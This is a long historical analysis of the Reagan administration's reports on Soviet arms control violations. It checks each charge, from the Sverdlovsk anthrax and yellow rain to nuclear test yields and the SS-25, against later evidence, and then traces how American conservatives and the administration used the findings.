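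The best public evidence for the biological weapons charge was an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Reagan told Congress in December 1987 that the United States had evidence of an accidental release of "large quantities" of spores from a banned facility, and that the newer Soviet accounts did not fit the meat explanation.

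Insiders then confirmed the biological weapons charge. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Soviet biological institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a large secret programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the organisation that ran much of it, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account, saying that the programme had employed tens of thousands of people. That same year Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged that the Soviet Union had continued an offensive programme after joining the convention, and ordered an end to it. He also said that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

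Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier found the meat explanation plausible, led a team to Sverdlovsk to check. In 1994 the team reported in *Science* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from a military laboratory, and that animals had died farther along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction shortly before people fell ill. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak, which is hard to reconcile with "large quantities", though Alibek believed the release was much bigger.

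The charge was therefore correct, and the reports probably understated the size of the programme. The advisory committee had also correctly listed Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, near Moscow, as weapons sites. Zagorsk turned out to have a military centre that worked on smallpox. But the Americans could not have proved much of this in public in 1984.

### "Yellow rain"

The January 1984 finding on biological weapons also charged that the Soviet Union had helped to produce, transfer and use toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Most of the public argument was about Southeast Asia. From the late 1970s, refugees from Laos said that aircraft had dropped a yellow substance on their villages, and they described vomiting, bleeding and deaths. Many of these refugees were Hmong, a hill people who had fought on the American side.

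In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence. A University of Minnesota laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons made by certain moulds, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. The government later reported trichothecenes in other samples, including blood and urine from people who said they had survived attacks. It argued that the toxins could not have occurred naturally in the region in that combination and at those concentrations.

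Meselson and several colleagues, including the bee specialist Thomas Seeley, proposed that the yellow spots were honeybee feces. Under a microscope, they found that the spots were mostly pollen from local plants and that the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. Asian honeybees leave their nests in large groups to defecate, often flying too high for people on the ground to notice, and their yellow droplets fall over a wide area. Meselson and Seeley were caught in such a shower in Thailand in 1984.

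American officials replied that the Soviet Union might have added pollen to the toxin to help victims inhale it. This is possible in principle, but it doesn't explain why anyone would use pollen that bees had already digested.

The evidence for the toxins was also weaker than it had first seemed. The US Army's laboratory and the British government's laboratory at Porton Down each tested many samples without finding trichothecenes. Mouldy food could account for traces in blood and urine. When an American team later interviewed refugees more carefully, many of the earlier accounts turned out to be second-hand or inconsistent.

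The government never withdrew the charge. In February 1985 the White House wrote that there had been no confirmed attacks in 1984 "according to our strict standards of evidence", and Reagan reported none in 1986 or 1987 either. This could mean that the Soviet Union and its allies had stopped, or that strict standards would have confirmed few of the earlier attacks too. The administration took the first view, and in December 1987 Reagan told Congress that the earlier attacks had given the Soviet Union valuable operational experience.

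Most scientists who have studied the question accept that the yellow spots were bee droppings. The Hmong may still have been attacked. Many of them certainly suffered and died, and a few researchers who have reviewed the medical records and declassified files still think a chemical attack is the better explanation. But if the attackers used an ordinary chemical, much of the legal case changes, because the Biological Weapons Convention covers toxins and not other chemical weapons. The toxin charge, which mattered most under the convention, is probably wrong. The General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, which was usually harsher than the administration, found that supplying or using chemical weapons in these wars had not breached explicit Soviet commitments under the 1925 Geneva Protocol, because the Soviet Union had reserved the right not to be bound towards countries outside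 it. The administration relied on the broader argument that customary international law forbade using such weapons first.

### Nuclear tests over 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody doubted that the United States could detect Soviet tests of that size, but there was disagreement about how to estimate their yield from the shaking they caused thousands of kilometres away.

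Seismologists did this in two steps, according to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*. They first calculated a magnitude from the P wave, the fastest kind of seismic wave and usually the first to arrive:

magnitude = log(A ÷ T) + C

Here A is the largest swing in the first few seconds, corrected for the instrument, T is the time one cycle of the wave takes, and C corrects for distance. Averaging over many stations gives the magnitude of the explosion. They then converted the magnitude into a yield Y, in kilotons, using a formula of the form

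magnitude = a + b × log Y.

The constants a and b have to come from explosions of known yield. The Americans had their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, but no reliable yields for the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The same bomb produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, because the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the wave's energy, while the older, colder rock under Kazakhstan lets more of it through.

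Published formulas show how large the difference is. One for well-contained explosions in Nevada has a = 3.92 and b = 0.81, and one for the main Soviet test site has a = 4.45 and b = 0.75. For a test of magnitude 6.1, the Nevada formula gives

log Y = (6.1 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.69, so Y ≈ 490 kilotons,

while the Kazakhstan formula gives

log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.20, so Y ≈ 160 kilotons.

The wrong formula makes a test close to the 150-kiloton limit look like more than three times the limit. A result of 160 kilotons is not evidence of cheating, because the measurement is not precise enough to distinguish it from 150.

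American seismologists had known about this problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. But when the two sides began to observe the limit in April 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre started reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the protests.

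In 1977 the monitoring centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the data suggested. In the example above, the full correction is about 0.4 of a magnitude, so half would lower the magnitude from 6.1 to 5.9, which the Nevada formula converts to about 280 kilotons. The real American constants were secret, so this calculation only illustrates the size of the effect.

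The panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. That makes sense for military planners, who would rather overestimate a weapon than underestimate it. But it is a poor basis for accusing another government of breaking a treaty, because it makes legal tests appear to exceed the limit. Measuring more tests doesn't correct this, because random errors tend to cancel but an error in the formula raises every estimate. A long series of apparent violations could therefore look like confirmation when the same mistake caused them all.

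Van der Vink and Paine report that, with the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons. All of them fell within the scatter expected if the true yields had been legal.

### How uncertainty became evidence

Officials described the American estimates as accurate to within "a factor of two". For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, this meant that 95 per cent of measurements would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really be 300. This was possible but unlikely, since the chance of a 300-kiloton test measuring 150 or less was under one in 40. A government planning to cheat also had to consider that the error might make its test look bigger than it was.

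The method could have been more accurate, too. Other kinds of seismic waves also give estimates of yield, and if their random errors are independent, combining n methods that are each good to a factor K gives

combined factor = K^(1/√n).

Combining two methods of estimating the yield of a Soviet nuclear test, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. This required seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, and the reports continued to use the older factor of two.

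The agencies themselves split three to three on the charge in 1987, according to *Presidential Report to the Congress* by Hafemeister, a physicist who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing that year. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the secretary of defence believed that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan broke the tie by keeping the charge of a "likely" violation. That word gave readers of the public reports no sign that half of the agencies, including the two with the most obvious technical expertise, rejected the finding.

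The March 1987 report mentioned that studies of the method were under way, and according to the State Department text of Reagan's order, the finding was to stand until they were complete. In December Reagan told Congress not to expect an update until the following spring. William Burns, the head of the arms control agency, defended the charge to Congress in June 1988. He said the United States could not yet verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union was complying, and that this was "why we say that it is likely" that the Soviets were not. This reasoning was mistaken, because being unable to rule out a violation is not evidence that one happened.

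### The joint experiment of 1988

Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates of yield with an American method called CORRTEX. Before a test, engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. As the shock wave expands, it crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the engineers estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The administration said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

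In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried CORRTEX at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. According to a Washington Post article that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit. The Soviet news agency Tass reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. American officials said that the test was clearly below the limit, and they were probably right, since a method with an error of 30 per cent will sometimes put a legal test over the limit. The administration had been reluctant to make the same allowance for Soviet tests.

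The Soviet half mattered more for the compliance charge because it gave the Americans an on-site yield measurement of a test in Kazakhstan. They could compare that yield with the test's magnitude to see how far off the Nevada formula was. Each government also gave the other the yields of five of its earlier tests, although the United States refused to publish the Soviet figures. Hafemeister writes that the CORRTEX measurements made it politically possible to drop the charge, and that the higher correction proposed by the geophysicists Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes turned out to be right.

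The 1990 compliance report no longer charged a "likely" violation. It said instead that "past evidence suggested" that a number of tests had exceeded the limit, which left open the possibility that the evidence was wrong. The two presidents signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the Senate approved the treaty that September with no votes against.

Van der Vink and Paine believe the administration used the uncertainty to hold off a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Hafemeister also thinks the decision was political. Their account of motives is open to doubt because Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which favoured a test ban, and Hafemeister had been on the losing side of the 1987 argument. But their technical argument doesn't depend on that account, and the administration's change of wording supports them.

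### The SS-25 and the limit on new missiles

The United States charged that the SS-25 (called the SS-X-25 during testing) broke SALT II's limit of one new type of light intercontinental missile. In February 1985 the administration changed its finding from a "probable violation" to a "violation", citing "convincing evidence" from two years of flight tests.

Moscow answered that the missile was only a modernised version of the older SS-13. "It doesn't look anything like the SS-13," Nitze replied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. The legal test, though, was whether the missile exceeded the treaty's 5 per cent limits, one of which applied to throw-weight.

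The Soviet Union later supplied numbers itself. In the data it declared under START in 1991, the throw-weight of the SS-13 was 600 kilograms and that of the SS-25 was 1,000 kilograms. Under SALT II a modernised SS-13 could have gone up to

600 × 1.05 = 630 kilograms.

The charge was almost certainly correct. The comparison is not exact, because START had its own counting rules, and Soviet officials argued in the 1980s that the Americans were measuring the SS-13 wrongly. But a difference in definitions would have to be very large to turn a 67 per cent increase into one of 5 per cent. American governments kept making the charge after the Soviet Union dissolved, and Hafemeister notes that a March 1993 report to Congress still listed the SS-25 as a violation.

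The fallback charge, that the SS-25's warhead was too light for an existing type, was weaker, but the administration's case did not need it.

### The SS-16 at Plesetsk

The SS-16 was a mobile intercontinental missile that shared its first two stages with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that SALT II did not limit. Adding the SS-16's third stage could have turned an SS-20 into an intercontinental missile, so the treaty banned the Soviet Union from producing, testing or deploying the SS-16 and specifically mentioned its third stage.

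The Americans suspected that the Soviet Union was keeping SS-16s ready for use at Plesetsk, the test range in north-west Russia. This was hard to establish, because crews could keep the missiles and the vehicles that carried them under cover, and a test range has innocent reasons to store missiles. In 1984 and again in 1985, the administration called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous" and the activity a "probable violation". Some senators were less careful, and a list printed in the Congressional Record gave the number of missiles at the site as 100 to 200.

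Drawing on a leaked secret report, Gertz (1986) wrote in February that the Soviet Union was probably removing SS-16s and their equipment from Plesetsk. The Americans treated this as further evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed the missiles. If the Americans had identified them correctly, the removal shows that the missiles were there, but not that they were on duty.

According to Russian histories of the missile forces written after the Cold War, two regiments with around 40 SS-16 launchers in all were on duty at Plesetsk from 1976 until the army withdrew them in the mid-1980s. If so, the administration's charge was right and its cautious grade was reasonable. The senators were also right about the violation but overstated the number of missiles by at least a factor of two.

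### Encrypted test signals

During a test flight, a missile radios back measurements of its performance, called telemetry. Each side listened to the other's telemetry to check whether new missiles stayed within the limits. SALT II banned encrypting these signals only "whenever such denial impedes verification".

Nobody seriously disputed that the Soviet Union was encrypting much of its missile test data. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984) put the share at more than 90 per cent for SS-X-25 tests. According to Gertz's *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts* (1985), a secret 1984 report said the coding had kept the United States from identifying the characteristics of new missiles.

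The encryption charge was hard to prove because the treaty barred only encryption that "impedes" verification and did not name the measurements that had to stay readable. Each side could therefore decide for itself whether the other's encryption impeded verification. To prove that a particular signal mattered, the Americans would have had to reveal what they were learning from the rest. Their charges were also somewhat inconsistent. If they had "convincing evidence" that the SS-25 exceeded the limits, encryption had not stopped them from checking the most important point. Their best answer was that making verification harder already impedes it, and that they had usable data on the weight of the SS-25's warhead from only one test.

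That answer is fairly persuasive, because it is hard to think of a reason to encrypt nearly all the signals from a missile of doubtful legality except to keep the other side from measuring it. But the charge depended on one of two possible readings of a vague sentence, and no later document has settled which is right. The negotiators of START effectively conceded that the old rule had been bad when they banned encryption, with narrow exceptions, and required each side to hand over recordings of its telemetry.

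### Smaller charges

The reports were probably also right that the Soviets gave poor notice of the exercise Zapad-81 and that their underground nuclear tests leaked radioactive material, but these were minor matters. Reagan conceded in December 1987 that the latest leaks posed no measurable danger to health and had no apparent military significance. The violations were still real, and the Americans could fairly complain that the Soviets refused to discuss them.

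### What separated strong findings from weak ones

The findings on the Krasnoyarsk radar and the SS-25 held up well because the Americans could observe the objects themselves and the treaties gave fairly definite tests. The radar stood in one place for years, and the missile had to fly to be tested. The yield charge also rested on a clear numerical limit, but the Americans had no direct measurement to compare with it and could only infer yields using a formula from another continent. They could easily observe the encryption, but the rule on it was vague.

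The charge about the biological weapons programme does not fit this pattern. The evidence was hidden and the Americans relied mostly on inference, yet they were right. Proving it took people from inside the programme, and nobody could have counted on that in 1984. From the published evidence at the time, it would have been hard to see why this charge deserved more trust than the one about yellow rain.

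Defenders of the reports say the grades dealt with this problem, because words such as "probable" and "likely" showed which findings were in doubt. George H. W. Bush's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance* (1991) described a later report as the administration's "best judgment at a given point in time". On this view, it is unfair to call a "likely" violation an error just because it turned out not to have happened. The administration also raised its grades for the radar and the SS-25 as evidence came in, and the New Paradigms Forum points out that the 1990 report recorded an "encouraging change" in the Soviet approach to compliance.

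This defence works well for the SS-16 finding, where the doubt was real and the grade reflected it, but less well for the nuclear tests. "Likely" ought to mean more likely than not, and the available evidence did not support that. The administration also took six years to change the wording, although much of the technical argument was already available in 1984.

The defence fails for yellow rain, because the administration expressed no doubt about that charge. It made the toxin charge and the biological weapons programme charge in the same sentence, concluding in both cases that the Soviet Union had "repeatedly violated" its obligations. A careful reader therefore had no way to tell that the programme charge was the best-founded on the subject and the toxin charge the worst.

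| Charge | Grade in the reports | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | "Almost certainly" a violation (1984), then "violation" (1985) | Soviet admission in 1989 | Correct |
| Offensive biological weapons programme | "Repeatedly violated" | Defectors from 1989; Yeltsin's admissions in 1992; the 1994 Sverdlovsk study | Correct, and probably understated |
| Toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan | "Repeatedly violated" | Pollen in the yellow spots; many samples without toxins | Probably wrong; never withdrawn |
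| Nuclear tests over 150 kilotons | "Likely violation" | Corrected formula; 1988 joint experiment; softer wording in 1990 | Unsupported |
| SS-25 as a second new type | "Probable violation" (1984), then "violation" (1985) | Soviet throw-weight figures of 1991 | Almost certainly correct |
| SS-16 at Plesetsk | "Probable violation" | Signs of removal in 1985–86; Russian histories | Probably correct |
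| Encrypted test signals | "Violation" | Heavy encryption not in dispute; meaning of "impedes" never settled | Facts correct, legal charge arguable |
| Notice of the exercise Zapad-81 | "Violated" a political commitment | Soviet compliance with newer rules from 1987 | Probably correct, but minor |
| Radioactive leaks from underground tests | "Violation" | Further leaks in 1987 | Probably correct, but minor |

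## What did American conservatives conclude from the findings?

The compliance reports mixed sound charges with weak ones, but the conservatives who relied on them in the 1980s rarely discussed the difference. They disagreed about how the United States should respond to a treaty partner that cheated. Some senators wanted to stop observing the old agreements and block new ones. Senator Malcolm Wallop thought the argument about violations missed the point. The Reagan administration used the findings to argue for missile defence and stricter treaties.

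### Treaties as a trap

Conservatives took their historical argument from the 1930s. In *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements*, his speech nine days after Reagan's first compliance report, McClure (1984) reminded the Senate that Japan and Italy had broken the naval treaties and that Germany had rearmed in defiance of the Treaty of Versailles. He said the United States kept observing the naval limits even after Japan publicly abandoned them. He also read out Winston Churchill's 1934 complaint that the British government knew Germany was rearming but shrank from saying so, because it would then have to stand by an accusation against a great power.

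Conservatives thought the danger came from the difference between the two political systems. An American president who wanted to cheat would have to hide the money from Congress and the weapons from the press, so the United States would mostly keep its promises, while Soviet leaders faced neither obstacle. A treaty with equal terms would therefore restrain the United States more than the Soviet Union, and the gap would widen for as long as Washington refused to admit it, which conservatives thought it habitually did. They pointed out that Henry Kissinger had both negotiated SALT I and overseen the judgement of whether Moscow was keeping it, and the Republican platforms of 1980 and 1984 accused Carter of a cover-up.

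In October 1985, three weeks before Reagan's first meeting with Gorbachev, Helms, McClure and Symms wrote to Reagan that no new treaty could win two-thirds of the Senate until the Soviet Union reversed its violations. They called continued American compliance with the SALT limits "unilateral disarmament and appeasement".

Conservatives also lobbied for harsher findings. Symms asked Reagan to upgrade two ABM Treaty charges to plain violations, one about testing air-defence equipment together with ABM equipment and the other about preparing a nationwide defence. The three senators blamed State Department bureaucrats for a statement that the Soviet Union had kept within SALT I's limits on missile numbers, and they wanted Reagan to withdraw it. Reagan's next reports still did not call either ABM charge a plain violation.

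McClure had his list of charges printed beside the president's report. Reagan's report covered seven issues, while McClure counted twelve violations of SALT II and nine of the ABM Treaty alone. The administration had charged that one radar was "almost certainly" illegal, but McClure listed six battle-management radars and claimed that the Soviet Union had already deployed a nationwide missile defence. He also claimed 95 per cent confidence that some nuclear tests had broken the 150-kiloton limit, although the formula used for the estimates was wrong.

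The trap argument doesn't depend on all of these charges being true, because one deliberate violation is enough to show that Moscow would cheat when it suited Soviet interests. But the harm to the United States depended on how much of each agreement the Soviet Union was breaking, and McClure's list was a poor guide to that.

### Wallop's "So what?"

Wallop, who sat on the Senate intelligence committee, published "Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?" in the summer of 1983. Symms put it in the Congressional Record on 3 August. On 17 October William Clark, the national security adviser, recommended it to Reagan as "tough" and "thought-provoking", and a stamp on his memorandum shows that the president saw it. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library holds both documents in the folder *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983).

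Wallop began with an argument between McClure and Joseph Biden, a Democratic senator from Delaware. McClure said the Soviet Union was testing two new types of missile when SALT II allowed one. Biden replied that under the treaty a difference in size did not count as a violation until after the twelfth test, and that there had been only three. Wallop thought Biden had a technical point and McClure a substantive one, but that neither had addressed what mattered, which was that the United States had built one new missile and was planning two more, while the Soviet Union had built four and probably had six on the way. The senators also disagreed about whether reloading a missile silo in a few days counted as "rapid", a term the treaty had not defined. Wallop was more concerned that the Soviet Union was practising for a second round of nuclear strikes.

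Wallop argued that treaties produced such disputes because of what they could limit. Limits on what made missiles dangerous, such as the number and accuracy of their warheads, would have required inspectors in Soviet factories and laboratories, and Moscow refused to admit them. American negotiators therefore limited what satellites could count, which in SALT I meant launchers. In the 1970s the Soviet Union replaced most of its single-warhead SS-11 missiles with the SS-17 and SS-19, which carried several warheads each and fitted within the limits on launchers. Wallop conceded that this was not a direct violation, so even a perfectly accurate compliance report would not have listed it as one, but he considered it the most important strategic change of the decade.

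The rest of his essay asks why democracies do so little about the violations they find. Politicians are reluctant to accuse a government that denies everything, especially if they have staked their reputations on the agreement. A leader who declares a violation has to propose a remedy, which will probably be expensive and frightening. Wallop's example was Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, who later admitted that he had not said Germany was rearming because he feared losing an election. There is also always a negotiation under way that an accusation might spoil, and each ally can cite the others' hesitation to justify its own.

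Wallop got some facts wrong. He wrote that the throw-weight of the new Soviet missile, later called the SS-25, differed by more than 200 per cent from that of any similar missile. By the figures Moscow declared in 1991, the increase over the SS-13 was 67 per cent. He also said that American scientists had changed their method of estimating Soviet nuclear tests because the old one "gave unpleasant answers", and that there was little reason to prefer the new one. In fact the new method was better, though the change had not gone far enough.

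These mistakes matter less than a weakness in the main argument. If the legal question were trivial, the treaty would be too, and the Krasnoyarsk radar would have been just another Soviet radar. The United States could demand its demolition only because both sides had agreed in writing where such radars could stand. Wallop himself seems to have found the legal question useful. In October 1987 he told the Senate that a Soviet missile test near Hawaii had violated at least three provisions of SALT II, and the next year he organised the letter urging Reagan to declare the radar a material breach.

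### After detection, what?

Wallop took his list of political obstacles from the strategist Fred Iklé, whose article "After Detection – What?" appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Iklé had already argued in a study for the research organisation RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), that the risk of detection will not deter a cheat who expects to gain more than he loses. When the article appeared, most experts were worrying about whether inspectors could detect a secret nuclear test. Iklé replied that a government would cheat anyway if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes the article in detail.

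A simple calculation shows why. Let G be the cheat's gain if nobody responds, p the chance that the other side detects the violation, and r the chance that it responds once it has. Suppose that a response wipes out the gain and also imposes a loss L. Cheating then pays on average if

(1 − p × r) × G > p × r × L.

If the injured country never responds, r is zero and cheating benefits the violator, however good the injured country's satellites are. If it detects 95 per cent of violations but responds to only one in five of those, p × r is 0.19, and the penalty must exceed 0.81 ÷ 0.19, or about 4.3 times the gain, to deter cheating. Perfect detection would lower that only to 4 times the gain, while responding to four detected violations in five would lower it to about a third of the gain. Once detection is good, responding more often therefore deters cheating much more than improving the satellites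 does.

Iklé separated responses that restore the earlier military balance from those that punish. If the response only restores the balance, a violator who is caught loses nothing, so cheating carries almost no risk, a bet Iklé described as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He therefore thought deterrence needed punishment, mainly renewed military spending, and that the injured country had to accept the cost and the risk of a faster arms race. He doubted that economic sanctions would work, since they are hard to sustain, and had even less faith in world opinion, because people forget.

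According to Roberts, opponents of arms control often quoted Iklé's question as if the answer were obviously "nothing". Iklé meant it as a real question and proposed what he called a programme to deter evasion. He later ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Nixon and Ford and was Reagan's under secretary of defense for policy. Arms Control Wonk's *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?* (2011) calls him a "thoughtful skeptic". Wallop used the obstacles Iklé had identified to explain why arms control fails, but Iklé had presented them as problems for a government to solve before signing an agreement.

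### A response that cost something

In late 1985 Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, tried to design such a response. Weinberger, in *Letter From Secretary of Defense Weinberger to President Reagan*, argued that earlier administrations had encouraged violations by letting them pass, and that penalties would protect arms control. His staff and the armed services had reviewed nearly 30 options, and he proposed four for an "Arms Control Compliance Act of 1986":

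- keeping Poseidon submarines that the SALT limits would have required the United States to scrap;
- replacing 50 old Minuteman II missiles with the newer Minuteman III;
- encrypting American test data, as the Soviet Union did;
- more research on defences against chemical and biological weapons.

The package would have cost about half a billion dollars. Weinberger wanted measures that the United States could reverse if the Soviet Union returned to compliance, and that did not look like an attempt to get money Congress had already refused. These were sensible criteria, because a penalty gives a country no reason to comply if complying won't end it.

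Wallop had blamed timid politicians for the lack of response, but the military chiefs also had budgetary reasons to resist one. Crowe (1985), in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Crowe)*, recognised the temptation "to express US anger in a dramatic fashion". But Congress was cutting the budget, and the chiefs refused to back new programmes at the expense of the modernisation already under way. The Pentagon faced the same problem when it looked for responses to the radar in 1988.

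### Dropping the SALT II limits

Reagan had called SALT II "fatally flawed" but promised in 1982 not to undercut the SALT agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In June 1985 he chose to dismantle a Poseidon submarine to stay within the limits. Later that year a group of senators cited 32 confirmed violations when they asked him to spare the submarines (U.S. Senate, *Letter to the President From Senate on Soviet Arms Control Violations*, 1985).

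On 27 May 1986 Reagan gave up the SALT limits. He named the SS-25, the encryption of test data and the Krasnoyarsk radar as continuing Soviet violations, and said that the United States would in future base the size of its forces on the Soviet threat, not on SALT standards (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, 1986). He also retired two more Poseidon submarines because refuelling them was not worth the money, which kept the United States within the limits for another six months.

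The limit it then broke was a combined one. SALT II allowed each side 1,320 missile launchers and bombers of the most heavily armed kinds, meaning launchers for missiles with several separately aimed warheads and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Reagan said that the United States would cross the line with its 131st such bomber, which implies that it had

1,320 − 130 = 1,190

of the missile launchers. The 131st bomber entered service on 28 November 1986. One bomber over the limit had little military effect, but a White House official told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the announcement was "a sea change" in the administration's thinking.

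Reagan's directive on the 1987 compliance report called Soviet violations the "primary reason" for abandoning SALT II, but in his statement he also criticized the treaty for reasons unrelated to cheating. It allowed each side 820 launchers for land-based missiles with several warheads, though in 1979 the United States had 550 and the Soviet Union about 600. It also did not limit the number of warheads directly, and Soviet ballistic missile warheads had grown from about 7,000 to over 9,000 since the signing. Still, Reagan had observed the treaty for five years despite disliking it. The violations probably explain why he could drop it in 1986 without conceding that the United States was breaking its word.

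The response failed one of Weinberger's tests. Reagan used the statement to ask Congress for the second 50 MX missiles, which it had been reluctant to fund, and he called his existing weapons programmes and missile defence research the most essential answer to Soviet noncompliance. Moscow had little reason to expect him to cancel these if it scrapped the SS-25.

In October 1987 the Senate refused by 55 to 44 to set aside a proposal from Dale Bumpers, an Arkansas Democrat, to make Reagan keep to key SALT II limits on launchers. John Warner, a Virginia Republican, called the vote a "thank-you note" to the Soviets for cheating. Bumpers and his allies conceded that the Soviet Union had broken parts of the treaty but said there was no evidence that it had broken the launcher limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes for Compliance With SALT II*. Bumpers thought Moscow would gain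 more if both sides abandoned the limits, because Soviet missile factories were still running.

Weinberger had already answered the point about factories in his letter to Reagan. He expected no surge in Soviet missiles, because more of them would add little to the Soviet ability to destroy American targets. But if he was right, the SS-25 had not added much either, and the main reason to punish the violation was to deter others.

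### The argument for missile defence

Conservatives had connected the radar with missile defence from the start. In August 1983, within weeks of the discovery, the Heritage Foundation urged the administration to speed up its own missile defence work and to leave the ABM Treaty unless Moscow could refute the evidence. The 1987 directive formally made Soviet noncompliance a factor in planning the Strategic Defense Initiative.

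American conservatives argued that the Soviet Union was preparing a nationwide missile defence, so the United States needed one as well. The radar was weak evidence for this, since it was for early warning. Their stronger argument was that if Moscow would break the ABM Treaty when it was convenient, the United States could not safely rely on the treaty to keep both countries undefended.

Iklé (1986), in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (Ikle)*, warned Weinberger that Moscow might hold the United States to the strictest reading of the treaty while breaking it in secret, and so gain a head start. He foresaw three choices for the next decade. The United States could withdraw fairly early, citing violations such as Krasnoyarsk, hold back and use the threat of its own defences to deter worse violations, or wait until the Soviet Union had cheated on a large scale and then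 try to catch up. In this scheme, the radar was most useful as a reason to leave a treaty that the administration already found confining, and the administration's critics worried that it would be used that way.

### Inspectors, and the INF debate

The administration's most constructive use of the findings was to demand better verification. The 1987 directive said that Soviet encryption and concealment showed why any new agreement had to be "effectively verifiable", and it told officials to emphasize this when briefing Congress and the allies. Wallop had argued that treaties were weak because Moscow would not admit inspectors, but by the end of 1987 Moscow had agreed to admit them.

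The INF Treaty abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could check each side's declared numbers, watch the missiles being destroyed, and make short-notice visits for 13 years. American inspectors could also be stationed permanently at the gate of a missile factory at Votkinsk, because the first stage of the SS-25 made there closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. The administration had at first wanted the right to inspect almost any suspect site. It retreated from this demand in 1987, when Gorbachev's negotiators showed they would accept intrusive inspection and American agencies and companies realised that Soviet inspectors would visit them too.

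When the Senate debated the INF Treaty in May 1988, a small group of conservatives tried to amend the text, which would have required renegotiating with Moscow. Helms's last amendment would have let either country scrap the treaty if the other gave false information about its missiles. It lost by 89 to 10, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*. It was the tenth amendment to fail, and none had won more than 26 votes. "I would admit that I am licked," Helms said. His worry about false data followed from the compliance findings, but the treaty already let either side withdraw on six months' notice, so the amendment would have added little protection and required a new negotiation.

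The Senate approved the treaty by 93 to 5 on 27 May, with Helms, Symms and Wallop voting against. The inspection rules clearly mattered to the senators who voted for it. Earlier that month, their leaders had delayed the debate until the two governments settled disputes about how inspections would work. It is harder to say how many votes the rules won, and Reagan's support probably mattered at least as much, since few Republicans wanted to call him soft on Moscow just before a summit there.

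The newspaper expected the hardest fight to be about American conduct. The Reagan administration had reinterpreted the ABM Treaty to permit wider testing of missile defences, and Democrats wanted to bind presidents to the meaning of a treaty that the Senate had approved. Symms and McClure had praised the reinterpretation in 1985, an awkward position for senators who demanded that Moscow keep to the letter of the treaty.

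### Were the charges a pretext?

Critics suspected that the findings were meant to end arms control. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* (late 1984) reported that some hard-liners seemed to hope a tough compliance report would prepare the way for leaving SALT. A 1985 study from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, said it had never been clear how much of the worry about verification was sincere and how much was a "convenient device" for avoiding agreements. When Weinberger's letter urging Reagan to be inflexible about SALT II leaked on the eve of the 1985 summit, the Soviet official Georgy Arbatov accused the administration of trying to "torpedo" the meeting, according to the New York Post's *Cap Cites 22 SALT Breaches* (1985).

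This was partly true. The administration kept its charge of a "likely" violation on nuclear tests even though half the agencies rejected it, and doubt about yields helped it resist a test ban. Symms and his allies wanted charges strengthened and a finding of compliance withdrawn, which is hard to explain as a concern for accuracy. Reagan's long-standing objections to SALT II would have led him to the same decision on the treaty anyway.

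The record does not fully support the suspicion that the administration wanted to sink arms control agreements. An administration determined to do that would not have signed the INF Treaty, and it would probably have declared the radar a material breach when 20 senators asked it to. The radar also did violate the ABM Treaty, as well-known supporters of arms control acknowledged. Paul Warnke, who had negotiated SALT II for Carter, testified to Congress at least twice that it was a violation. Gerard Smith, who had led the American team that negotiated the ABM Treaty, said the same in print, as did McGeorge Bundy, George Kennan and Robert McNamara, according to Arms Control Wonk. They had good reason to want the treaty to survive, and they seem to have judged that defending the radar would harm it more than admitting the violation.

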